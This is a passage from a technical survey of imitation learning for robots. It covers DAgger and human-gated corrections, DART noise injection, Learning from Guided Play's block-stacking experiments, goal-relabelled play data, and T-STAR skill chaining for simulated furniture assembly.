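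For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate what each button press would do. The learner had to choose buttons based on a description of the squares around Mario. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled steps, and the score was the average distance Mario covered in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

Cloning levelled off at a low score, mainly because no demonstration showed Mario standing right up against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before it reached one. The cloned policy often ran Mario up against an obstacle and got stuck there. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states with the action that would free him, and later policies learned it.

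With DAgger, Mario travelled an average distance of 2,980 when the learner acted alone after the first round, and slightly farther, 3,030, when the expert's share of the actions halved with each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a learner acting alone fills the early data with thousands of steps in which Mario is stuck at the same obstacle, while an occasional action by the expert frees him and lets the rest of the run supply more varied states. Their reasoning resembles Pomerleau's about long straight roads. Learning was much slower when the expert's share fell by only a tenth per round.

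A third experiment tested handwriting recognition. A program read words letter by letter, and its guess at each letter could help with the next. Without the previous letter, it got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained it on its own earlier guesses, reached 85.5%. The improvement may be modest because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

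### A joystick that does nothing

Correcting a learner is harder on a real machine than in a game that can restore the kart after each fall, and harder for a person than for a planning program that can label any state immediately. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes using DAgger on a small camera-guided drone. While the drone flew under its current policy, the pilot moved a joystick to indicate the right command, but the joystick had no effect on the flight. To give the pilot some feedback, the researchers drew a vertical line on the screen that slid left or right with the joystick.

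The pilot also had to react to unexpected turns, so if the drone suddenly swerved towards a tree, the corrective label came late. With ten images per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, for example, each image gets the command meant for the image three frames earlier. The researchers could collect labels only in a "safe" region, not in every situation the policy got into, so DAgger's guarantee holds only if training can find a policy that stays inside that region.

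*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) questions whether recording corrections is always worth the effort. Its experiments, in a simulated grid and on a physical robot, suggest that people find it hard to label the states a robot reaches on its own and are prone to mislabel them. Ordinary demonstrations may do about as well if the learner is flexible enough to fit the expert closely and has enough data. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' results on simulated benchmarks, but a flexible learner and plentiful data don't help with states that the demonstrations leave out.

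### HG-DAgger: the human takes the wheel

DAgger mixes the expert's actions with the learner's, so the expert controls the machine part of the time. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this can make matters worse when the expert is a person. Control switches at random from one step to the next, so the steering seems to respond with a delay, and people adapt to the delay or overcorrect. The recorded actions then no longer reflect normal driving.

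In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the person judges that the situation has become unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers back to a safe position and hands control back. The dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations, and only the stretches driven by the person are added to it. These additions are *recovery data*, demonstrations that begin from a mistake or an unusual state and lead back to the task. The person can feel the effect of every action they record. Unlike DAgger, HG-DAgger doesn't label the seconds before the takeover, when the learner was drifting towards danger.

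Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave around stationary cars placed roughly every 30 metres. Each method started with a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had a larger share of control. The suspected cause is that the apparent steering delay had begun to spoil the labels.

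Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real car and simulated obstacles, with a safety driver on board. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger had no departures or collisions. The reported rates imply only about a kilometre of driving each for cloning and DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues caution that the tests have limited statistical weight. The cloned policy's six departures are stronger evidence than the two-incident difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger.

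The interventions can also show where the data are sparse. The learner was a group of networks, whose outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar states. Kelly and colleagues recorded the amount of disagreement at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a warning threshold. In simulation, runs that began with disagreement above this threshold had about 12 times as many collisions and 20 times as many road departures per metre as runs that began below it.

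All this depends on the expert noticing danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule out HG-DAgger for tasks where the expert can't. If the expert takes over too late, the recording shows the expert failing to recover, and the data would be better without it.

### DART: disturbing the expert

The noisy demonstrations in the previous section avoid handing the machine to a half-trained policy. An earlier paper, *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), gives a rule for how much noise to add, which is that the noise should resemble the errors the learner will make. If the learner's commands are typically 3 mm off, noise of 0.1 mm will rarely take the expert to the states the learner will reach, and noise of 30 mm will mostly take the expert to states that don't matter.

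DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) first collects some demonstrations and trains a policy on them. It then measures $e_t = \hat\pi(s_t) - \pi_E(s_t)$, the difference between the learner's command and the expert's in each recorded state, and computes

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t e_t^{\top}\right].$$

This matrix shows how large the learner's errors are in each direction and how errors in different directions are correlated. DART draws the noise for the next demonstrations from a normal distribution with this covariance, multiplied by a chosen factor because the learner's errors are probably larger when it acts than on the expert's states. If the typical error is 3 mm sideways and 1 mm vertically, multiplying the covariance by 3 gives typical noise of about 5.2 mm and 1.7 mm. The recorded label is the command the expert intended, without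 the noise.

In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger, but the two differed greatly during training. On the most complex body, a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data received over 80% less reward than the expert. On a physical robot, each of those poor runs could be a fall. Noise of equal strength in every direction, not fitted to the learner's errors, did not work well.

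Laskey and colleagues also asked four people to teach a Toyota robot to push food packages aside until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more at each of three noise levels. The success rate was 49% with no noise, 79% with a noise factor of 3 and 72% with a factor of 6. The stronger noise may have made the robot too hard for people to control. DART's theory assumes that noise doesn't change the expert's behaviour, but people may well behave differently when they are struggling to control a jerking arm.

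### Corrections on recent robots

Researchers still use rounds of human correction with today's much larger policies. *Recova* (2026) reports that training on data from such rounds raised a robot's mean success across its tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. Adding separate recovery skills, which the robot could use after a failure, raised it to 87.5%. In a task that involved drawing a mahjong tile, the human took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The second figure is rough because there were so few episodes. If the true takeover rate were one in four, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none in seven episodes.

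*Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested which parts of a corrected run to keep, using a robot that folded boxes and hung up jackets. The initial policy, trained on human demonstrations, completed an average of 6.82% of the task. This figure measures progress through the task's stages, so it can rise without the robot finishing more often.

| Training data added | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete corrected runs | 50.68% | 79.77% |
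| Human interventions only | 47.27% | 69.77% |

Keeping only the interventions, as HG-DAgger does, gave most of the improvement, but the complete runs, which also contain the stretches where the policy needed no help, did better. When the researchers removed the original human demonstrations from the final training set, progress was still 73.41%. Those demonstrations were still useful for training the initial policy, because collecting successful runs on the robot would often have been difficult without a policy that could at least begin the task.

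In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people steered π0.5 with occasional guidance instead of taking over completely, and the system trained it on a filtered selection of the resulting runs. On three real tasks, success rose over the rounds while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same. *BEE* (2026) is based on the observation that people correct a robot consistently in some directions of movement and variably in others. Its policy stays close to the human corrections where they agree and uses reinforcement learning to look for better actions where they don't. It succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods, but this figure reflects the robot's own practice as well as the human corrections.

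In *Pixel-UMI*, each round let the policy complete more stages of the task, and people could correct its failures in later stages only once it reached them. The same process could fill a gap between separately recorded sub-tasks. Once the arm can pick up the red block, it reaches the point where it should move towards the green one, and a person can take over and show it how. But if the operator still resets the scene as soon as the red block is in the gripper, the policy never enters the gap during training, so nobody can correct it there.

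## Block stacking learned from sub-tasks that were reset one by one

In *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) taught a simulated robot arm to stack blocks with the help of sub-tasks that an expert had recorded separately. They used *reset-based collection*, resetting the scene after each success, so no recording ran from one sub-task into the next. As a result, the gripper never held a block in the recordings for the sub-task of opening the gripper. When the policy for opening the gripper took over while the arm was holding the blue block above the green one, the arm carried the blue block away and dropped it on the tray.

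An earlier version of the study, from a 2021 workshop, also tested *play-based collection*, in which the expert performs one sub-task after another, starting each where the last one ended. This sped up learning on most tasks, but the finished policies were no more successful, and on one task they were worse.

### One policy and one classifier for each task

The scene has a Franka Emika Panda arm, a tray, and a blue and a green block with 4 cm sides. Each block has a marked zone on the tray, with a slot in the middle that fits the block with less than a millimetre to spare. The arm has four main tasks. In Stack, it puts the blue block on the green one. Unstack-Stack begins with the green block on top of the blue one, so the arm must take it off first. In Bring, the arm moves the blue block to its zone, and in Insert it puts the block into the slot.

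The auxiliary tasks are simpler and help the arm practise. Open-Gripper and Close-Gripper open and close the gripper while the arm stays near a block. Reach brings the gripper to within 1.5 cm of the blue block, Lift raises the block by more than 6 cm, and Move-Object keeps it moving smoothly for a second. Bring also serves as an auxiliary task for Insert.

The expert was a program that Ablett, Chan and Kelly had trained by reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards. They recorded 1,000 state-action pairs for each task. In the data they released with the code for *Learning from Guided Play*, 800 of these pairs come from ordinary demonstrations and the other 200 are additional final states, each paired with an action of zero.

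The method extends adversarial imitation learning by giving every task its own policy and its own classifier. If $D(s,a)$ is again the classifier's probability that a pair is the expert's, now for one particular task, the reward is

$$r(s,a) = \ln D(s,a) - \ln\left(1 - D(s,a)\right).$$

This is 2.2 for $D = 0.9$, zero for $D = 0.5$ and −2.2 for $D = 0.1$, so the learner gets a negative reward for behaviour that doesn't look like the expert's.

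During practice, a *scheduler* selects which policy controls the arm. Each episode lasts 18 seconds, or 360 steps, and the scheduler selects a policy for each of its eight 45-step periods. In half of the episodes it selects at random, with a probability of 0.5 for the main task and the rest split equally among the auxiliary tasks. In the other half it follows a hand-written sequence, such as Reach, Lift, Stack, Open-Gripper and then the same four again.

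All the steps go into one shared store, and every policy learns from all of it. The Stack policy can therefore learn from steps taken while Open-Gripper was in control. After training, the main policy runs alone, without the scheduler. Training took 2 million steps, or 4 million for Insert. At 20 steps per second, that is about 28 and 56 hours of robot time.

### Where a sub-task starts

A reset puts the two blocks at random places on the tray and the gripper at a random point 5 to 14.5 cm above it, fully open and always empty. In practice episodes, only the first of the eight periods begins this way, and each later one begins wherever the previous policy stopped. The table follows the sequence of Reach, Lift, Stack and Open-Gripper, assuming that each policy has completed its sub-task.

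| Sub-task | Recorded start | Start in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Gripper open and empty, blocks on the tray | The same, or just after Open-Gripper has released a block |
| Lift | The same | Gripper at the blue block |
| Stack | The same | Blue block held in the air |
| Open-Gripper | The same | Blue block held over the green one |

The policy can still have examples of a state even if no recording starts there. To lift a block from a reset, the expert has to reach it, grasp it and raise it, so the Lift recordings contain many states in which the gripper is at the block. Likewise, the Stack recordings pass through the state in which the arm holds the blue block in the air.

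The Stack recordings also contain complete stacks. A run succeeds only when the blue block has touched the green block for half a second without touching the tray or the gripper, so the expert must have let go of it. Any gap between the separately recorded sub-tasks affects the auxiliary policies directly, but it affects the Stack policy only through the practice data that the auxiliary policies generate.

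Open-Gripper is different because a reset leaves the expert with almost nothing to do. The gripper is already open, and the task counts as complete once the expert has commanded it to stay open for ten steps. At that rate, 800 state-action pairs would be about 80 half-second recordings of an empty gripper hovering over the tray. The density ratio is then infinite for every state with a held block, and those are the states where Open-Gripper is most useful. It comes directly after the main task in all of the hand-written sequences.

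### Open-Gripper carries the block away

Ablett and colleagues collected the Open-Gripper data in this way. When the scheduler chose Open-Gripper while the arm was holding the blue block above the green one, the policy moved the blue block away before dropping it on the tray. They point out that this matches the expert's recordings better than releasing the block on the spot, because a reset came before every recorded run.

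An example with made-up numbers shows how the reward formula could lead to this. If the policy drops the blue block on the green one at once and hovers there for the rest of its 45 steps, the classifier might give these states a $D$ of 0.2, because none of the Open-Gripper recordings for Stack start with one block on top of the other. The total reward is then $45 \times (-1.39) \approx -62$. If the policy instead spends 15 steps carrying the block away, at $D = 0.1$, and then hovers for 30 steps over two blocks that lie apart on the tray, at $D = 0.8$, the total is $15 \times (-2.20) + 30 \times 1.39 \approx 9$. Reinforcement learning would favour the second course because a brief period of unfamiliar behaviour leads back to familiar states.

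A cloned Open-Gripper policy might not have had this problem. The expert's gripper command is "open" in every reset-based recording, so a network that always outputs "open" fits the data perfectly and would also release a held block. But a network that does something else when the gripper is holding a block could fit the recordings too. This is an inference from how cloning works, and the paper doesn't test it.

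The behaviour also left the Stack policy with fewer completed stacks to learn from, since Open-Gripper would have added one to the shared store by releasing the blue block on top of the green one. Ablett and colleagues say that the original data harmed the algorithm's performance but do not report by how much.

They fixed this by changing how the Open-Gripper recordings begin. The expert now performs one of the other sub-tasks for the first 45 steps and then switches to Open-Gripper, so some of the recordings show it releasing a block. Close-Gripper had a corresponding problem, since the expert closed the gripper on empty air straight after the reset. Its recordings now begin with 15 steps of Lift, so in many of them the gripper closes on a block.

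Ablett and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler remedy, which was to write policies by hand for both gripper tasks, such as a rule that opens the gripper and keeps the arm still. They also tried hand-written rewards. Both harmed performance considerably, and the paper does not explain why.

### The cost to reuse

Separate recordings can be reused across tasks, an advantage partly lost in the new Open-Gripper data. A recording of Reach that starts from a reset is equally useful for learning Stack or Insert. Five of the auxiliary datasets could in principle serve all four main tasks, so 9,000 pairs would be enough to learn them all, with 1,000 for each auxiliary task and each main task. Methods that learned one main task at a time used 6,000 or 7,000 pairs for each, or 25,000 in all.

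In the corrected Open-Gripper data, however, half of the pairs are specific to one main task. For example, they may show the expert releasing the blue block on the green one, which is of little use for Insert. Each main task therefore needs 500 Open-Gripper pairs of its own. This raises the total to about 10,500, which is still much less than 25,000. The published count is based on reusing the whole Open-Gripper dataset, and the exception appears only in an appendix.

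### Recording without resets

Play-based collection extends this correction to every sub-task. A program picks the next sub-task at random, and the expert carries it out from wherever the last one ended. In large unscripted play datasets, by contrast, a person decides what to do next. Ablett and colleagues still reset the scene every 360 steps (18 seconds), but the recordings between resets include many transitions from one sub-task to the next.

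The 2021 version compared play-based data with reset-based data. Each task had 9,000 state-action pairs, far more than in the 2023 version, and each method ran with five random seeds for four million steps. The arm learned Stack, Unstack-Stack and Bring faster with play-based data, but its final success rate did not change significantly. On Insert, its final success rate was lower with play-based data.

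The faster learning is what one would expect if the auxiliary classifiers and policies had data that better matched their starting states during practice. The final success rate hardly changed, perhaps because the reset-based recordings already showed the main task from start to finish, and the main policy was tested from a reset, as the expert had been recorded. With enough practice, the learner could reach a similar success rate with either dataset. Five seeds are also too few to detect a small difference.

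The lower success on Insert is harder to explain. One possibility is that play-based data spread a fixed number of examples over many more starting states, most of which never occur in a test. That could matter most on Insert, where the block has to fit into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

The data here is less reusable than when only the Open-Gripper data is corrected. If the expert reaches for the blue block straight after stacking it, the Reach recording starts with a stack, whereas in a session for Insert it starts with the block in its slot. Each main task then needs its own version of every auxiliary dataset. The 2023 version uses reset-based collection for all tasks except the two that involve only the gripper, where it changes the opening steps of the recordings. This gives the classifiers examples of held blocks while losing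 fairly little reusability.

### Hovering over the green block

Ablett and colleagues also trained Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an existing form of adversarial imitation learning, on 6,000 pairs from Stack alone. DAC never learned to grasp the blue block. Instead, it learned to move the empty gripper to the green block and hover there. The pairs came from complete stacks, so missing recordings did not cause this failure.

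The recordings include an arm above the green block, because every stack ends there. The classifier gives some reward for being there even if the blue block is still on the tray. To earn more, the learner would first have to go to the blue block, grasp it and bring it along, but its early attempts fail. The policy has reached a *local maximum*, where it matches part of the expert's behaviour and any small change lowers its reward. Ablett and colleagues call such a reward deceptive, because following it leads away from the full task.

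They reproduce the problem in an example with only six states: the start, reaching for the blue block, grasping it, lifting it, hovering over the green block, and having dropped the blue block. An episode has five steps. The expert reaches for the blue block, grasps it, lifts it, moves it over the green block, and stays there for the last step. A shortcut leads directly from the start to hovering over the green block without the blue one.

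The true reward is 1 for each step the learner stays at the green block and −5 for taking the shortcut, but the learner doesn't receive this reward. Instead, a perfect classifier gives the learner +1 for each state-action pair that occurs in the demonstration and −1 for any other. The learner's first three practice episodes compare with the expert's path as follows.

| Episode | True total | Total from the classifier |
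|---|---|---|
| 1: takes the shortcut, then hovers for four steps | −1 | 3 |
| 2: reaches the blue block, drops it, starts again, takes the shortcut, hovers | −4 | −1 |
| 3: reaches and grasps it, drops it, starts again, takes the shortcut | −5 | −1 |
| Expert's path | 1 | 5 |

The expert's path would also earn the most reward from the classifier, but the learner has not yet completed it. After the three episodes, the learner estimates the value of taking the shortcut from the starting state at 0.49 and the value of moving towards the blue block at 0.13. Unless it occasionally tries a random action, a policy that picks the action with the higher estimate will take the shortcut every time and gather no further evidence about the alternative.

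An auxiliary task changes this. If a second classifier receives only the first three steps of the expert's path, it gives −1 for hovering, so the shortcut followed by four steps of hovering now earns −5 in total. This gives the auxiliary policy an incentive to practise reaching, grasping and lifting. Its steps go into the shared store, so the main policy can learn from them that this route leads to the green block with the blue one in the gripper.

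Learning from Guided Play matched the expert's success rate on Stack, Unstack-Stack and Insert, and came close on Bring. DAC did very poorly on all four. After 600,000 steps on Stack, the arm trained with Learning from Guided Play was grasping and moving the blue block and had nearly stacked it. When Ablett and colleagues switched off the scheduler, so that the arm practised only Stack, it did worse than with any of the schedulers they tried, so the auxiliary recordings alone did not produce the improvement. How the scheduler chose tasks mattered much less. Random selection without the hand-written sequences was about as good, and a learned scheduler was slightly slower.

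The method still reached the expert's level on Stack with half of the recordings, or with only every twentieth step from them. It also did so without the extra emphasis on final states, which supplied 95% of the expert examples for training the classifiers in the main experiments. That emphasis speeds up learning, but it was not enough to make DAC succeed.

### What cloning could do with the same recordings

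Ablett and colleagues trained two kinds of cloned policy. Single-task cloning used 6,000 or 7,000 pairs recorded only on the main task. It did better than DAC and equalled Learning from Guided Play on Bring. Multitask cloning trained a policy for each task, without any practice, on the same 1,000 pairs per task as Learning from Guided Play. It did reasonably well on many of the auxiliary tasks, such as Lift, but poorly on the main ones. They found the same pattern in the 2021 version, with 9,000 pairs per task.

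The length and precision of the main tasks are more likely causes of the poor results on them than the reset gap, since the cloned main policies learned from complete demonstrations and ran alone. If a stack takes four seconds, 800 pairs contain only ten stacks. To stack a block, the clone has to reach, grasp, carry and release it without a serious mistake, while lifting one requires only the first part of this sequence.

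Test episodes on the auxiliary tasks also began with a reset, so the good results show only that each cloned policy performs well from the kind of start in its recordings. A clone of Lift could pass this test and still fail when it takes over from a policy that has just left the blue block on top of the green one.

The experiments also add to the earlier evidence on held-out error. One version of cloning set aside 30% of the recordings and kept the policy from the point where the error on them stopped improving. This common way of avoiding overfitting produced much worse policies than training for the full two million updates.

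Ablett and colleagues also tried cloning all the policies first and then training them with reinforcement learning, but the final performance was considerably worse than when reinforcement learning started from scratch. They describe the transition from cloning to reinforcement learning as an open problem.

### Examples of the finished state

The group later removed the demonstrations almost entirely. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained the arm on examples of finished tasks. For the block tasks, they used 200 final states per task from the Learning from Guided Play recordings. The scheduler again switched between the main task and the auxiliary tasks, of which there were four: reach, grasp, lift and release.

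In the main version, the learner receives a positive label for the example states and a negative one for everything it does itself. It then estimates the *value* of each state and action, which is the total future reward it can expect from there. No state should be worth more than a finished task, but the policies for the different tasks take the arm into many different states, and the estimates for unfamiliar ones can become far too high. In simulation, this led to policies that grasped both blocks at once or nearly inserted the wrong block instead of completing the task.

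The remedy is a penalty on values outside the possible range. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value, $Q_{\max}$ the average value of the example states and $Q_{\min}$ the lowest possible value, the added loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Q(s,a) - Q_{\max},\,0)^2 + \max(Q_{\min} - Q(s,a),\,0)^2\right].$$

Suppose finished stacks have an average value of 9, and the network assigns a value of 12 to a state in which the gripper holds both blocks. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is $10 \times 3^2 = 90$. An estimate between the two limits incurs no penalty. With this penalty and the auxiliary tasks, the arm learned all the block tasks reliably, but without the penalty its performance on them deteriorated as training went on.

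Ablett and colleagues added 200 steps from complete expert runs to the 200 final states for each task, in one version with the expert's actions and in another without them. Both additions lowered peak performance. They hypothesize that the learner received as much reward for an intermediate state, such as holding a block in the air, as for a finished stack, so it had less reason to continue. They did not test this explanation separately, but it resembles what happened with DAC, where the classifier rewarded the arm for hovering over the green block without having brought the blue one.

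A cloned policy needs recordings of those intermediate states, but a policy that learns by practice can learn to get through them without recordings, which may even hinder it. The drawback is that practice takes time. On a real Panda arm, the method took about 100 minutes to learn to open a drawer and about 200 to learn to open a door, while the version without auxiliary tasks and the value penalty learned neither. These were simple movements, along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door. Collecting the examples took less than a minute, because a person only had to move the arm by hand into a few successful positions.

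Final states don't show where a sub-task began, but the choice of examples still determines what counts as success. For the simulated block tasks, half of the release examples still come from the particular main task, as in the Open-Gripper data, and include blocks that the expert has released on a stack or in a slot. If all the examples showed an open gripper above two separate blocks on the tray, a finished stack would not resemble any of them, and the release policy might again have a reason to put the blue block somewhere else.

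## Joining sub-tasks: continuous play and furniture assembly

A *sub-task boundary* is the point where one sub-task ends and the next begins. Reset-based collection doesn't record these boundaries, which is why the arm in the previous section carried off a block it should have released. Play-based collection records them along with the sub-tasks. Researchers can also record the sub-tasks separately, train a skill on each recording, and then adjust the skills until each ends where the next can start.

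### Turning play into goals

For *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues recorded a person playing with a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. The operator steered the arm in virtual reality and did whatever seemed interesting. In one stretch, the operator picked up the block, pushed the door aside with it, dropped it in the cabinet and later dropped it off the table. Nobody reset the scene, divided the recording into tasks or labelled what was happening.

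A policy cloned directly from such a recording would learn only to play. Lynch and colleagues therefore add goals afterwards. They cut out a random window, on average about 32 steps or one second long, and treat its last state as the goal. The operator's actions did lead from the first state to the last, so they are a valid example of how to get there, even if the operator had something else in mind. The policy receives the current state $s_t$ and the goal $s_g$, and training minimises

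$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t=1}^{\kappa}\ln\pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_g),$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of steps in the window. This is behavioural cloning with one extra input.

Half an hour of play contains 54,000 steps, and a window can start at almost any of them. The windows also cross sub-task boundaries. If the operator closes the drawer and then reaches for a button, the switch falls inside 31 different windows of 32 steps. In some of these, the arm starts at the drawer and is on its way to the button in the goal state.

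Because people reach the same goal in different ways, the recorded actions can conflict. Someone might place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in, and an average of the three may well miss the cup. Lynch and colleagues deal with this by adding a *latent plan* $z$, a list of numbers that represents how the operator reached the goal. During training, a recognition network computes $z$ from the whole window, and the policy uses it to reproduce the actions. A proposal network receives only the start and the goal and is trained to predict which plans the recognition network would produce. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_\pi + \beta\mathcal{L}_{KL}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two networks' distributions over plans are and $\beta$ sets its weight. In a test there is no finished window, so the proposal network generates a plan, the policy follows it for about a second,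 and the proposal network generates another.

### Results on 18 tasks

Lynch and colleagues tested the policy on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer, pressing a particular button or putting the block on a shelf. For comparison, they recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, about 90 minutes in all, and trained a separate cloned policy on each set. To give the play-trained policy a task, they set the scene to the first state of a held-out demonstration and used its last state as the goal.

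The single play-trained policy succeeded in 85.5% of its attempts on average, against 70.3% for the 18 cloned policies. With only 30 minutes of play, it still reached 71.8%, matching the cloned policies with a third of the recording time. The 85.5% is harder to interpret than the 71.8% because these experiments used up to three hours of play, twice the length of the demonstrations. The play-trained policy also received the goal state as an input, which the cloned policies did not. All the policies in these experiments received exact object positions instead of camera images.

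Lynch and colleagues attribute the advantage of play data to its broader coverage. They took 11 measurements of the scene, such as the block's position and how far the drawer was open, divided each into ten bins, and counted the distinct combinations in each dataset. Ninety minutes of play contained 4.2 times as many combinations as 90 minutes of demonstrations, and 14.4 times as many as the same amount of random movement.

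They also moved the gripper up to 0.4 metres from its usual starting position before the policy took over. As the distance grew, the cloned policies' success fell quickly, while the play-trained policies' success fell much less. A sub-task boundary poses a similar problem, since the arm starts wherever the last activity left it. But each run tested only one task from a prepared starting state, so the results don't show whether the policies could do several tasks in a row.

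The play-trained policy sometimes tried again after a failure. In one run it needed three attempts to close the sliding door, and in another it knocked over the block it was supposed to pick up, then picked it up anyway. Lynch and colleagues did not see this in the policies trained on demonstrations. They suggest that it comes from the mistakes operators make during play. When an operator drops a block and picks it up again, the recording includes an example of recovery that anyone assembling expert demonstrations would throw away. The evidence consists of individual runs, with no count of how often the policy recovered.

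Play also leaves to chance which activities follow one another. The demonstrations lasted about three seconds each, and at that pace half an hour of play would contain 600 activities. Eighteen kinds of activity can follow one another in 324 ways, so even if all of these were possible, each would occur fewer than two times on average. An operator with a favourite object would leave many of them out. Lynch and colleagues assume that the play is reasonably balanced, and they expect this assumption to be brittle for a robot that learns over a long period. A goal state also can't specify how to do something, such as opening the drawer slowly.

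### Robots that play by themselves

Play data still takes a person hours to collect. In two studies from 2026, a person collects a little data and the robot collects the rest alone. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot hand that turns a cube in its fingers. The researchers cloned a policy from about 15 minutes of human play with no particular goal, then let the policy play on its own and recorded about 700,000 steps of experience in simulation.

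Relabelling later states as goals, much as Lynch and colleagues had done, gave limited results on these data. Asked to turn the cube to an orientation more than 90 degrees away, the trained policy came within 0.6 radians (34 degrees) in 53.9% of 128 simulated trials. He and colleagues then used the same recordings to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what a sequence of actions will do. The play policy proposes 1,024 action chunks, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the hand carries out the start of the most promising one before the process repeats. This raised success to 91.4%. The recordings therefore contained the necessary movements, but the relabelled policy could not reliably combine them to reach a distant goal.

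He and colleagues also compared a deterministic play policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, with one that samples from several actions. Their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 0.192 and 0.181, and during autonomous play they covered 87.6% and 98.8% of the possible orientations. Transition coverage differed far more, at 55.4% and 84.2%, because the deterministic policy reached many of the same orientations through a narrower range of movements. Counting only visited states would have missed most of this difference. On a physical hand, planning succeeded in 90.0% of trials and undirected play in 38.3%, although the paper's conclusion describes the hardware results as provisional.

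In *Autonomous Functional Play with Correspondence-Driven Trajectory Warping*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left a real robot arm to play with a toy pineapple and a bowl. They chose six tasks so that the end of one is a possible start for another. After putting the pineapple on the shelf, for instance, the arm can move it back to the table or into the bowl. A vision-language model plans which task to attempt and judges from camera images whether it worked. The system more often picks tasks with few successes, so the robot can't spend the whole session on its easiest task.

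The arm started with ten human demonstrations per task. In 26 hours it made 1,946 attempts and succeeded in 1,085. People stepped in five times, mostly because the bowl had landed upside down. Liang and colleagues then trained a Diffusion Policy for each task on the successful runs. These policies did about as well as policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations, between 141 and 202 per task.

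The policies trained on human demonstrations had trouble with starting states taken from the play session, such as a tilted bowl or tangled objects. The simpler program that had run the session, described below, did better on all six tasks with only ten demonstrations per task. This suggests that demonstrations from tidy starts, even in large numbers, miss many of the states that one task leaves for the next. Liang and colleagues did not include the policies trained on play data in this comparison, so it is unclear whether those would have handled these states.

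### Furniture from separately trained skills

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, kept their skills separate and worked on the boundaries between them afterwards. Their simulated arm assembles a table by attaching four legs to a top, and a chair by attaching two supports and the front legs to the seat, and then the seat to the back. Each attachment is a sub-task with its own policy. A scripted program supplied 200 demonstrations per part. The policies learned by practice, with a reward that combined adversarial imitation with a hand-written measure of progress. During this initial training, every part lay within 2 cm and 3 degrees of a standard position.

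A skill's *initiation set* $\mathcal{I}_i$ contains the states from which it succeeds, and its *termination set* $\beta_i$ contains the states in which its successful runs end. Two skills fit together if

$$\beta_{i-1} \subset \mathcal{I}_i.$$

Separate training does nothing to ensure this. While attaching one leg, the arm may knock another 10 cm across the workspace. The first policy has completed its sub-task, but the next one now has to pick up a leg from a position that was not in its training data. Lee and colleagues move the arm back to a standard pose after each part, so in their experiments mainly the furniture parts end up in unfamiliar positions.

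An earlier method, policy sequencing, widens the range of start states by continuing to train each skill from the states in which the previous one ended. This works for short sequences, but a skill that starts from more varied states also tends to end in more varied ones, and the next skill has to work from all of them. Suppose each skill increases the spread of the loose parts by half. A spread of 2 cm for the first skill would become 6.75 cm for the fourth, and the area in which a part may lie would be more than 11 times as large.

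Lee and colleagues' method, T-STAR, also narrows the end states. For each skill they train a classifier $D_{i+1}$ that should give 1 for states from which the next skill has succeeded, and 0 for states in which the current skill ended. The current skill's reward is then

$$R_i = \lambda_1 R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3\,\mathbb{1}[s \in \beta_i]\,D_{i+1}(s),$$

where the $\lambda$ are weights and the last term applies only when the skill has succeeded. If the arm attaches a leg and leaves the other parts in order, $D_{i+1}$ might be 0.9. If it attaches the leg equally well but scatters the rest, $D_{i+1}$ might be 0.2, so practice gradually favours the tidy way. The skills still train on each other's end states, which means that the experiment compares widening alone with widening and narrowing together.

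| Training after the separate skills | Table: average progress | Table: completed | Chair: average progress | Chair: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening start states only | 63% | 59% | 77% | 0% |
| Also narrowing end states | 90% | 87% | 89% | 56% |

With widening alone, the arm learned to attach the first three chair parts but not the last. The published chair figures are not fully consistent, since a robot that never attaches the fourth part can't average more than 75%. Lee and colleagues also compared 300 end states of the third chair skill at several points in training. With widening alone, these states spread out as the skill learned to handle more starting states, while with narrowing they moved closer together. This supports the proposed explanation, at least for the skill just before the one that failed.

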